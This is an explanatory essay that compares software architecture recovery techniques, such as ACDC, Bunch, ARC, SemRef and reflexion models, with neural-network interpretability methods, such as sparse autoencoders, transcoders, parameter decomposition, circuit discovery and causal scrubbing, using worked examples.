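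‖h − D · z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The method discards whatever D · z fails to reproduce, which can be a lot. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed like one trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Other researchers could predict much of the discarded part from the original activations, so it isn't just noise.

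A feature can also miss inputs that fit its label. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that doesn't respond to "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A researcher who traces spelling through the general feature would overlook that word, much as someone using Bash's include data would overlook a real function call.

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point, not the computation that produced them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts its output, again through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can replace every MLP block with these features and trace how one feature affects another.

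That tracing works best under favourable conditions. Researchers can make the replacement match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only by copying the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors and adding a correction for the remaining error at each layer. Barez and colleagues report that without those aids, when transcoder features fully replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's only about half the time. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another.

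Even matching outputs wouldn't show that the connections are right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that behaved the same way. This looks a lot like the problem with transitive links, although the comparison is an inference from the two results. In both cases, an edge from A to C hides the role of B. A software engineer can go back to the direct links, but a researcher who has only the transcoder's circuit may not know that B exists.

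### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, because they do the computing. Its first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a version that could handle slightly larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a small but complete language model with a method called VPD.

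VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, plus a remainder that training keeps small:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. In the earlier network with two inputs, both hidden units receive x₁ + x₂, so a single piece that reads this sum and writes it to h₁ and h₂ can account for all the input weights. The natural unit of the weights therefore spans two neurons that the earlier explanation treated separately.

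For each piece and each position in a text, a second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a factor between g and 1, and penalises changes in the model's output. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, completely or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces. Without this requirement, two pieces that add 3 and −3 to the same quantity might both seem unimportant, because removing them together changes nothing. VPD tries random combinations and also searches for the ones that change the output most.

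The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each position. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, which supports the idea that heads are the wrong units. The researchers could also edit the model by hand to change how it predicted emotions.

The decomposition still loses a lot of performance when only some of its pieces are used. With all the pieces switched on, the copy performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces that VPD marked as important, it performed as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training, depending on the cutoff. The GPT-4 result was similar, but that test replaced activations at only one layer, while these pieces covered nearly every weight matrix of a tiny model.

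Some combinations of the unimportant pieces also could not be removed safely. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the copy's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83. After 160 steps, they diverged by 25.3. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reasonably argues that a good decomposition need not withstand every possible attack, but this one falls well short of the goal that motivates it. In the main comparison, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same performance. That clear lead disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods for the same objectives, although VPD performed better on tests that differed from its training.

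### Training models with readable units

Developers can avoid some of this work by training a network whose units are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had few connections, so spreading a concept over many neurons became difficult.

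On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall performance. One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing quote.

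A circuit's small size is only a proxy for how understandable it is, so a second example is more convincing. A model averaged its "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to determine whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list should dilute this average and make the model omit the second bracket. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

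This approach leaves no remainder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, but it requires studying a newly trained model instead of the original. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, which makes them impractical at frontier scale. Gao and colleagues also trained bridges, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the quote signal in the sparse model and carried that change across, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and both tests covered very simple behaviours.

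The replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match the models' "true computations". If that's right, readable units make a circuit easier to draw but don't guarantee that it's correct.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested even smaller units, single weights in MLP layers. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

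| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights have no reliable short description. A rule that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The fall from 12% to 0.4% for Pythia-70m is a reason to be cautious about any label that researchers have tested only on the examples that suggested it.

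### How far do errors in the units carry?

Errors in the units limit later steps. A grouping method can ignore a false link, but it usually can't infer a link that nobody extracted. Small errors also accumulate. A method with an independent 95% chance of finding each of the nine edges in the quotation-mark circuit would find the whole circuit only 63% of the time.

Better facts aren't enough on their own, because even with symbol dependencies the recovered architectures remained far from the certified ones. For Bash, most techniques even got better MoJoFM scores from data that lacked nearly all the direct links between its main files. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that the underlying facts were right. Interpretability has a similar problem, as with the transcoder that matched a toy model's behaviour with the wrong connections.

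The important difference is that errors are easier to find in software dependencies than in a neural network's features. Lutellier and colleagues checked 343 randomly chosen symbol dependencies by hand and found none that were wrong. They did not systematically look for missing dependencies, but an engineer who suspects one is missing can open the file and search for the call. A researcher who suspects that a feature is wrong can only compare it with other imperfect decompositions or test what happens when the network runs without it.

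## Grouping and selecting units automatically

Once engineers have a dependency graph, they can run a program that proposes components. Three of the best-known programs group files by different criteria: control over other files, dense links, or shared vocabulary. Interpretability researchers also run programs over a graph of units and connections, but usually to find the few parts behind one behaviour.

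Two unrelated methods share the name ACDC. ACDC (clustering) is Vassilios Tzerpos's method for grouping software files. ACDC (circuits), short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, prunes a neural network's connections.

### ACDC (clustering) and the dominator pattern

ACDC (clustering) looks for patterns that developers use when they describe their own systems, according to Lutellier and colleagues. The main one is the subgraph dominator pattern. One file dominates another if every path to the second file passes through the first. In the household program, `totals` dominates `rules` and both readers, because `page` can reach them only through `totals`. ACDC puts a dominator and everything it dominates into one cluster.

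York University's *ACDC Algorithm* lists the steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Group the contents of each source file, and pair each header with the file that implements it.
2. Sort the resulting modules by how many others they use, fewest first. Set aside any module with more than 20 incoming links, which is probably a utility, or more than 20 outgoing links, which is probably a dispatcher.
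3. Go down the list and test whether each module is a dominator. If it is, create a subsystem and take the dominated modules off the list, unless there are more than 20 of them.
4. Repeat the search with the set-aside modules included, then group the utilities and dispatchers that remain.
5. Give every leftover module to the subsystem that depends on it most, a step called orphan adoption.

York University advises against using the algorithm on systems with fewer than 100 source files, but six are enough to illustrate it. `chart` and the two readers use no other files, so they can't dominate any. `totals` comes next and forms a subsystem with `rules` and the readers. `page` dominates every other file, so its subsystem contains `chart` and the whole `totals` subsystem. The result shows reasonably well which file controls which, but it merges the engineer's input and analysis components.

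A single link can also change which units dominate others. If the new file that emails a monthly summary calls `rules` directly, that call creates a path to `rules` that avoids `totals`, so `totals` no longer dominates anything.

The limits of 20 are meant to keep clusters readable, but the results can still be very uneven. *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACDC divided ArchStudio into 241 modules, although the certified architecture has 57. One module held 246 of the 2,305 files, and 80 held one file each. Lutellier and colleagues got more than 2,000 clusters for Chromium, compared with 67 in the certified architecture.

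Researchers disagree on whether ACDC is deterministic. Link's team reported that ACDC always gave the same result for the same code, while Lutellier's team treated it as non-deterministic and averaged five runs. The two teams used different implementations, which may explain the disagreement.

### Bunch and the modularity score

Bunch turns recovery into an optimisation problem. It gives every possible grouping a score, called modularisation quality, and searches for the grouping with the highest one. In the version called TurboMQ, each cluster i gets a cluster factor

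CFᵢ = μᵢ / (μᵢ + ½eᵢ)

where μᵢ is the number of links inside the cluster and eᵢ is the number of links between it and other clusters, in either direction. A cluster with no internal links scores 0, and one with no external links scores 1. TurboMQ is the sum of the cluster factors.

The household program has five links: `page` to `chart`, `page` to `totals`, `totals` to `rules`, and `rules` to each reader. The engineer's three components score as follows:

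| Component | Internal links | External links | Cluster factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: `read_csv`, `read_pdf` | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysis: `rules`, `totals` | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Display: `chart`, `page` | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **TurboMQ** | | | **1.07** |

Six files can be grouped in 203 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all, but twenty files can be grouped in more than 51 trillion ways. Bunch therefore uses either a genetic algorithm or hill climbing, which starts from some grouping and keeps moving files as long as the score improves. Steepest-ascent hill climbing compares all the available moves and takes the best, while nearest-ascent takes the first improvement it finds.

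The best single change to the engineer's grouping is to move `rules` in with the readers, which raises the score to 1.47. The best move after that puts `totals` with `page` and `chart`. This leaves two clusters, each with two internal links and one external link, for a score of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. No other grouping of these files scores higher.

So the optimum is not the engineer's design. The two readers belong together because they do the same kind of job, but neither uses the other, and a score based on links gives no credit for that. Layered programs often contain groups like this. (TurboMQ also has biases that make it easy to cheat, such as a preference for very many clusters.)

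The grouping depends on the search algorithm as well as the score it optimizes. On one set of Chromium dependencies, Lutellier and colleagues got a MoJoFM of 31% with nearest ascent and 71% with steepest ascent, even though steepest ascent ran out of time and they had to use an intermediate result.

*Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure by Bunch that is harder to excuse. Libxml2, a C toolkit for XML files, has a module called `trio` that formats text for printing. The module should be easy to find, because 14 of the 17 links involving its eight files are internal. By the formula above, its cluster factor would be 14 / (14 + 1.5), or 0.90. Bunch nevertheless put the eight files in a cluster with 31 others.

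Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to `xpath.c`, a file that many modules use as a gateway. `trio`'s links to it make up less than 1% of the file's 1,359 detailed dependencies, but Bunch counted a link between two files the same way however many dependencies it represented. This explanation is plausible, but the high cluster factor for the correct answer suggests that the search may also have got stuck.

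### ARC and the words in the code

Developers name code after what it does, and ARC uses those names to find a program's concerns. *Enhancing architectural recovery using concerns* (Garcia, Popescu and colleagues, 2011) defines a concern as a software system's "role, responsibility, concept, or purpose".

ARC first reduces each file to a bag of words, which counts the words in its identifiers and comments but ignores their order. It then uses a topic model, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, to represent each file as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Nobody labels the topics in advance, and ARC treats each one as a concern.

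Every file then has a list of topic proportions. `read_csv` might be 80% a topic with the words "file, column, parse" and 20% a topic with the words "payment, amount, category". `read_pdf` might be 70% and 30%, and `rules` 10% and 90%. ARC then uses hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups until it reaches the number of clusters the user asked for. With these invented numbers, ARC would merge `read_csv` and `read_pdf` first and recover the input component that Bunch broke up.

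Sources disagree about whether ARC also uses dependencies. Link and colleagues describe it as clustering on both topics and dependencies, while Lutellier and colleagues say it doesn't use dependencies. In a comparison between the methods, a good score for ARC could be evidence that words are enough only if Lutellier and colleagues are right.

Words were not enough for ARC to recover the `trio` module in Libxml2. The module contains 1,811 of the 1,857 uses of the word "trio" in Libxml2, but ARC still split its files across three clusters. It also added an unrelated configuration file to one of them, probably because that file contains 11 of the other 46 uses.

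Zhang and colleagues built SARIF, a method that combines dependencies, words and folders. It recovered `trio` exactly, and over nine systems it was on average 36.1% more accurate than the best earlier method. SARIF also gives some kinds of dependency more weight than others. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights that produced the most modular clusters in 100 popular projects per language. Choosing weights this way requires no certified architectures, but it assumes that the most modular grouping is the right one, and the household program is a counterexample.

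### Finding a circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example in circuit discovery is a task called indirect object identification. In the earlier sentence about Mary and John at the shop, John's name appears twice and the model should finish with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found the circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and its core has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

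To find such heads, researchers measure the behaviour, usually as the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". They also need a "corrupt" prompt for comparison, which might change the second "John" to "Mary" and so reverse the right answer. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one component's activation with its activation from the corrupt prompt and measures how much the score difference changes.

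ACDC (circuits) automates the search. As Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, it starts with the full graph of connections between components. It removes a connection if the measured behaviour stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's, and the remaining connections form the circuit. Testing each connection requires a run of the model, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail.

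This method is greedy, so the order of the tests can matter. Suppose two heads can each supply the name "Mary" on their own. Removing the first changes nothing, because the second still supplies the name. Removing the second then breaks the behaviour, so the method keeps it. Testing them in the opposite order would have kept the first head instead. Wang and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over some of the copying when a researcher disables the name movers.

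Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of runs with an estimate. For a connection from u to v, the score is

s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u is the activation of u on the original prompt, x′_u is its activation on the corrupt one, and L is the measured behaviour. The first factor is how much the signal differs between the prompts. The second is the slope, or how strongly L responds to a small change in the input of v. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores for every connection at once.

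The estimate fails where the slope changes quickly, as in the earlier two-input network. Its second hidden unit was h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output was h₁ − 2h₂. If the original input is (1, 0) and the corrupt input is (1, 1), overwriting the connection from x₂ to h₂ with its corrupt value switches h₂ on and lowers the output from 1 to −1, so the connection's true effect is 2. But on the original input, h₂ is exactly at the corner of its function, where software normally takes the slope to be zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of 0.

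A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the corrupt and original values. The same connection scores 1.6 with five points and 1.9 with twenty, and its score approaches 2 as more are added, but each extra point requires more computation. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default and say that its circuits are highly stable when they resample the data.

Their software library offers thirteen discovery methods. Eleven need pairs of prompts, which are easy to write for sentences about Mary and John but hard to write for most real data. Seth and colleagues call this requirement the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. The other two methods need only ordinary prompts. One learns a mask over the model's components, and the other splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts. Seven of the methods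 have been tried in the library only on indirect object identification in GPT-2, so a method that works there may be well adapted to that one famous circuit.

Attribution graphs use learned features as nodes instead of heads. The method replaces the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed for one prompt. One feature's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by a constant, so researchers can compute every link and discard the weak ones.

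Indirect object identification is an awkward case for this approach because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, while the most interesting step in the circuit changes where the name movers attend. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and researchers could supplement the graph with a separate study of the attention patterns.

### Does circuit discovery correspond to clustering?

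Methods in both fields take a graph and return a simpler one, but they aren't direct counterparts because their results cover different amounts of the system. ACDC (clustering), Bunch and ARC assign every file to a component. A circuit for indirect object identification covers only that behaviour, and the heads outside it may be essential for everything else the model does.

Two other software techniques, program slicing and feature location, are closer. Program slicing starts from one value at one point in a program and finds all the statements that could affect it. Feature location finds the code that implements something users would recognise, such as exporting a file. In the household program, a slice for the food total would include `totals`, `rules` and both readers, but not `chart` or `page`. A dynamic slice covers only one run, so for a run on a CSV file it could also leave out `read_pdf`.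 This resembles an attribution graph for a single prompt. A circuit that researchers find from many similar prompts is more like the code found by feature location.

| Method | What it uses | What it returns | What happens to the other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (clustering) | Patterns in the dependencies | Components for the whole system | Orphan adoption assigns them |
| Bunch | Number of links within and between groups | Components for the whole system | There are none |
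| ARC | Topics in names and comments | Components for the whole system | There are none |
| Program slicing | Dependencies that lead to one value | The code that could affect that value | Left out |
| ACDC (circuits) | Effect of removing each connection | A subgraph for one behaviour | Left out |
| EAP | Estimated effect of each connection | A ranking, which a cutoff turns into a subgraph | Left out |

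Slicing lets an engineer rule out a lot of code without running the program or setting a threshold for which effects to ignore, because most pairs of files have no path between them in a given direction. In a transformer, the residual stream lets nearly every component affect nearly every later one, so a slice based on possible effects would return almost the whole network. Circuit researchers therefore have to measure the size of each effect and decide which are small enough to ignore.

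A collection of circuits doesn't divide a network into parts, because one head can take part in several circuits. Similarly, a hundred slices of a program wouldn't identify its components, although a file that appeared in nearly all of them would probably be a utility. Combining circuits into a description of the whole network's architecture is a separate problem that finding circuits faster doesn't solve.

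### Clustering a network's weights

Interpretability has a much better match for Bunch. In the 2021 paper *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Daniel Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the size of each weight as the strength of a link. They then looked for groups of neurons with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

Their score was the normalised cut. For a cluster with μᵢ links inside it and eᵢ links leaving it, the normalised cut is

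eᵢ / (2μᵢ + eᵢ) = 1 − CFᵢ

and the score for a grouping is the sum over its clusters. For a fixed number of clusters, the grouping with the lowest normalised cut is therefore exactly the one with the highest TurboMQ, provided both are applied to the same graph. The search is different, since Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. But in mathematical terms they were asking Bunch's question about a neural network.

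They found that trained networks were typically more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The second result means that training had arranged the weights, not just changed their sizes. A later study by some of the same researchers tested whether the clusters do anything distinctive. It found that even clusters based only on weights could pick out neurons that were important to the network's performance and responded to related features of the input.

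That is evidence of modular structure, but it's weaker than evidence of an architecture. In the household program, the most modular grouping put the categorising rules with the file readers, and the mistake was clear only from the file names. Neurons have no names, so a researcher has to test each cluster to find out what it does, and a cluster that mixes two jobs may look much like one with a single complicated job. The experiments also mostly used image classifiers, where each layer feeds the next. In a transformer, the residual stream connects distant layers directly, so a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a link.

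### Recovery with language models

Names in source code are most useful to a system that can interpret them. ARC can detect that two files share words, but a language model can also identify that `read_csv` and `read_pdf` do similar jobs despite their different names.

SemRef, the method in the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to correct the output of older recovery tools. It first has the model split modules that are too broad and merge single-file modules that belong together. It then looks for misplaced files with a formula. The strength of file f's dependence on module m is

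Dep(f, m) = (1/|m|) · Σ 1/in(g)

where |m| is the number of files in m, and the sum covers each file g in m that f uses. The number of files that use g is in(g), so a link to a popular utility counts for little. If f depends more strongly on another module than on its own, the language model reads summaries of both modules and decides where the file should go.

In the engineer's grouping of the household program, `rules` depends on the input module with a strength of ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 and on its own module with a strength of 0. The formula therefore marks `rules` as possibly misplaced, the same mistake Bunch made. A language model could use the summaries to determine that `rules` sorts payments and doesn't load files, and leave it where it was.

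SemRef then arranges the modules in a hierarchy and revises it from the top down until nothing changes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the output of ten tools for nine projects with known architectures, and all 90 results improved. On average, the corrections closed 17.72% to 43.35% of the gap to a perfect score (the normalised gain), depending on which of five similarity scores was used. Correcting the recovered architecture of Chromium, which has 11.7 million lines of code, cost $2.72 with GPT-4o-mini.

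Those gains depend partly on information from the known architecture. A hierarchy has several levels, and Zhang and colleagues scored the level whose number of modules was closest to the number in the known architecture. A maintainer wouldn't know which level that was. Scoring the top level instead reduced the gains to between 13.2% and 24.0%, and scoring the bottom level gave gains of 11.8% to 35.1%. On average, still only about 28% of the known components had a close match in the corrected architectures, compared with 12% before correction.

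SemRef's corrections are still encouraging. In Bash, SARIF had split the six job-control files across three modules. SemRef put them in one module, named it "Job Manager" and wrote a summary that resembled the developer's description. It also broke up a module that the developers call `general`, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this division is reasonable too. They may be right, since developers often use a folder called `general` for files that fit nowhere else.

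Other researchers have had language models produce the architecture directly. Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared their system, ArchAgent, with DeepWiki, a commercial tool that writes documentation for code. Thirty software engineers checked the two systems' diagrams of eight large public projects against the published ones. They scored the diagrams by F1, which both missing and false elements lower. ArchAgent averaged 0.966 and DeepWiki 0.860.

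That near-perfect score may be inflated, because ArchAgent takes documentation as well as code as input, and its language model may have seen descriptions of well-known projects during training. The engineers' own company code is a better test, though a less direct one. When Pan and colleagues withheld dependency information there, a score combining F1 with how well the diagram captured the business logic fell by 0.11 with one model and 0.07 with another, so language models evidently still need the dependency graph.

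Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan got much worse results on a wider range of code in *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (2026). They generated 4,137 diagrams for 340 open-source projects, using three language models with zero, one or ten worked examples in the prompt, plus two kinds of agent. A language model judged the diagrams' clarity, completeness and consistency, and people judged a sample of 110 for accuracy and level of detail.

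Without examples, 40.0% of the diagrams failed on clarity. One example reduced this to 31.0%, and ten reduced it only slightly further, to 30.8%. The best system was ArchView, an agent the researchers built for the task, and the worst was Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. ArchView failed on clarity 22.6% of the time and chose a suitable level of detail in half the cases.

The diagrams were usually valid but typically too fine-grained, showing classes and functions where an architect would have shown components. For the household program, such a diagram would have a box for every function in `rules` and nothing labelled "analysis". ACDC, which uses a very different method, failed similarly when it produced 80 single-file modules for ArchStudio.

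The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5, which are all far behind current models, so its failure rates are weak evidence of what a model could do today. The reference diagrams also came from a collection of about 15,000, of which 75% were never updated after their creation, so some generated diagrams may have received lower scores for describing the current code correctly.

Better models won't necessarily solve the granularity problem, because the right level of detail depends on what the reader wants to do. Sathvika and colleagues found in a pilot study that the models' diagrams often addressed no clear concern, so in the main study they told the models which concern each diagram should address and whether to show structure or behaviour.

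## Checking a person's hypothesis against the system

Clustering programs group code into candidate components, which an engineer then has to interpret. An engineer can also sketch the design first and use a tool to compare the sketch with the code. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they guess what a circuit computes and then intervene on the network to test the guess.

### Reflexion models

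Engineers often reason about a program from boxes and arrows on a whiteboard. According to Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, these sketches are almost always inaccurate. Their method shows the engineer where the sketch is wrong:

1. The engineer states a design, meaning a few components and the links expected between them.
2. A tool extracts the actual links from the code, such as every call from one function to another.
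3. The engineer writes a map that assigns files or functions to components.
4. A second tool uses the map to turn links between functions into links between components, and compares these with the expected ones.
5. The engineer looks into the differences, revises the design or the map, and repeats the comparison.

If H is the set of expected links and S is the set that the tool found, the reflexion model has three parts:

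- convergences, H ∩ S: expected and present
- divergences, S \ H: present but not expected
- absences, H \ S: expected but missing

In the eroded version of the household program, `read_csv` calls `chart` to draw a progress bar. The engineer might expect display to use analysis, analysis to use input, and display to use input directly to list the original payments. Ignoring links within a component, the tool would then find two convergences, a divergence from input to display, and an absence from display to input. The divergence is a design violation in the code, while the absence is the engineer's mistake about how the code works.

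Murphy and colleagues first illustrated the method on NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code. A developer who knew how Unix systems usually manage memory, but didn't know NetBSD, drew the usual design. The map needed only seven lines, because one line could cover every file with "pager" in its name. The tool found unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, which moves data between memory and disk. After reading them, the developer concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager. Anyone who plans to change either part needs to know about this dependency. The session took an hour, not counting the extraction of the calls.

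### The Excel case

A Microsoft engineer later used reflexion models to find and extract components from Excel, which had about 1.2 million lines of C. The University of Washington's *Case study* reports that this code contained about 15,000 functions in roughly 400 files. The engineer's design had only 15 components. Using a 971-line map, the tool compared the design with 119,637 calls and data references in about four minutes on an ordinary PC of the time.

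*Reengineering with reflexion models* (Murphy and Notkin, 1997) reports that an engineer learning Excel's code produced a first model in a day and refined it for four weeks. The engineer estimated that learning the code equally well by other means might have taken up to two years. No second engineer tried those other means to test this estimate, but even a much smaller time saving would be impressive.

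The University of Washington's *Experimental re-engineering* reports 81 convergences, 46 divergences and 15 absences from the comparison. So the engineer, who had worked at Microsoft for more than ten years, had not expected 36% of the links in the code, and 16% of the links the engineer did expect were missing.

A later model covered 99% of 131,042 calls and data references, according to the University of Washington's *A refined Reflexion Model*. This means the map assigned nearly all the code to some component, but it doesn't show how much of the code matched the design. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1997) say in *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* that the map grew to more than 1,600 entries, and that many of the differences remained unexplained after four weeks, almost all in parts of Excel that didn't matter for the task.

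The tool doesn't show why a difference exists. In the compiler gcc, for example, the function `flow_analysis` calls `oballoc`, which the map had placed in an unrelated component. An engineer could reasonably respond by adding a utilities component, which changes the design and the map but not the code. An absence may likewise mean only that the engineer forgot a map entry.

A convergence can also mislead. The engineer working on gcc expected one stage of the compiler to call the next, and the first comparison found a link between them. But when Murphy and colleagues separated calls from data references, the expected calls were missing. The first comparison had found a link only because the first stage used the second stage's data.

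### What a part means

A reflexion model could confirm that the display component uses the analysis component without showing that the analysis component analyses anything. If someone renamed the six household files `f1` to `f6`, the dependency graph would fit just as well with a program that sorts laboratory samples by species.

*The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) named the problem of discovering the human concepts behind a program and matching each one to the code that implements it. The paper contrasts saying that a program "reserves an airline seat" with saying that it calls `reserve(seat, customer)` if a seat is available. It argues that a tool can recognise a sort or a search from the code's structure, which more or less defines those concepts. But no algorithm can infer with certainty that operations on numbers represent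 airline seats. A person infers this by combining weak clues, such as names, comments, which lines the programmer placed together, and knowledge of the subject.

They illustrate this with the code of a debugger, which pauses programs at chosen places called breakpoints. A reader who sees the variables `brkpts` and `brkat` can guess what they store and soon find the functions that set and restore breakpoints. The graph of function calls doesn't connect these functions to the routine that takes over when the program hits a breakpoint, because the hardware starts that routine and no line of code calls it. But a reader who knows that every such debugger needs this routine can search for other functions that use the same variables and find `bpint3`.

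Biggerstaff and colleagues also built an assistant called DM-TAO, which used a small network of hand-entered concepts to suggest meanings for code. They tested it on about 600 lines in which they had identified 27 important concepts. It recognised the 20 that were in its network and made three false suggestions, so the test mostly shows that it could find concepts its builders had already entered. They concluded that nobody would ever completely automate concept assignment, though partial automation would be useful.

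That forecast now looks less likely to hold for source code, because language models can supply some knowledge of nearly every subject a program might deal with. It's less clear how much that knowledge helps with a neural network, which lacks most of the clues Biggerstaff and colleagues relied on.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to test a claim about what a part of a network means. The researcher writes a simple model of the algorithm and states which part of the network matches each variable. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

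Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* explains this with a network that adds three numbers. A researcher might suppose that the network first computes S, the sum of the first two numbers, while keeping the third number as w, and then adds S and w. The test is an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another:

| Run of the simple model | S | w | Output |
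|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Input 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Input 1, 3, 5, with S copied from the second run | 9 | 5 | 14 |

If the researcher thinks a hidden unit, L3, stores S, the next step is to run the real network on 1, 3, 5 with L3 set to its value from the run on 4, 5, 6. An output of 14 supports the claim. A different network might store the sum of all three numbers in L3 and copy it to the output. That network would also add perfectly, but the same swap would give 15.

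Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the second network has a task accuracy of 100% and an interchange accuracy of 10%, because the two predictions agree only when the third digits are equal. Stanford AI Lab reports that real networks can also have perfect task accuracy but imperfect interchange accuracy.

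The researcher still has to decide which part of the network to match with S. There are astronomically many candidates, since S could be stored in any combination of units, so researchers usually narrow the choice with probes or with estimates of which units affect the output. This matching has the same job as the engineer's map in a reflexion model and gives the researcher similar freedom to adjust things until they fit. (With no limit on how complicated the matching may be, almost any algorithm can fit almost any network.)

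Geiger (2025) extends the theory to cover many other methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. A shared theory should make it easier to compare what these methods test.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a procedure that derives tests from the hypothesis being assessed. This replaces a practice the paper criticizes, in which readers had to understand both the explanation and the network very well and then use their own judgement to assess a result.

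A hypothesis consists of a graph G of the network's actual computation, a simpler graph I that interprets it, and a correspondence c that assigns each node of I to a node of G. Whenever two nodes are linked in I, the corresponding nodes must be linked in G. Anything in G without a counterpart in I is supposed to be irrelevant to the behaviour.

Redwood Research gives the example of a network that should output "true" if the first or second of three numbers is greater than 3. In the hypothesis, unit A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the checks, and C doesn't matter. Two kinds of replacement should then be harmless:

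- A's activation on the input 5, 6, 7 can be replaced with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
- C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, choosing the other inputs at random. If the network then does much worse, the hypothesis is missing something. Redwood Research takes the replacement values from other inputs because zeros and averages can push a network into states it never normally enters, as the average did in the earlier two-input network.

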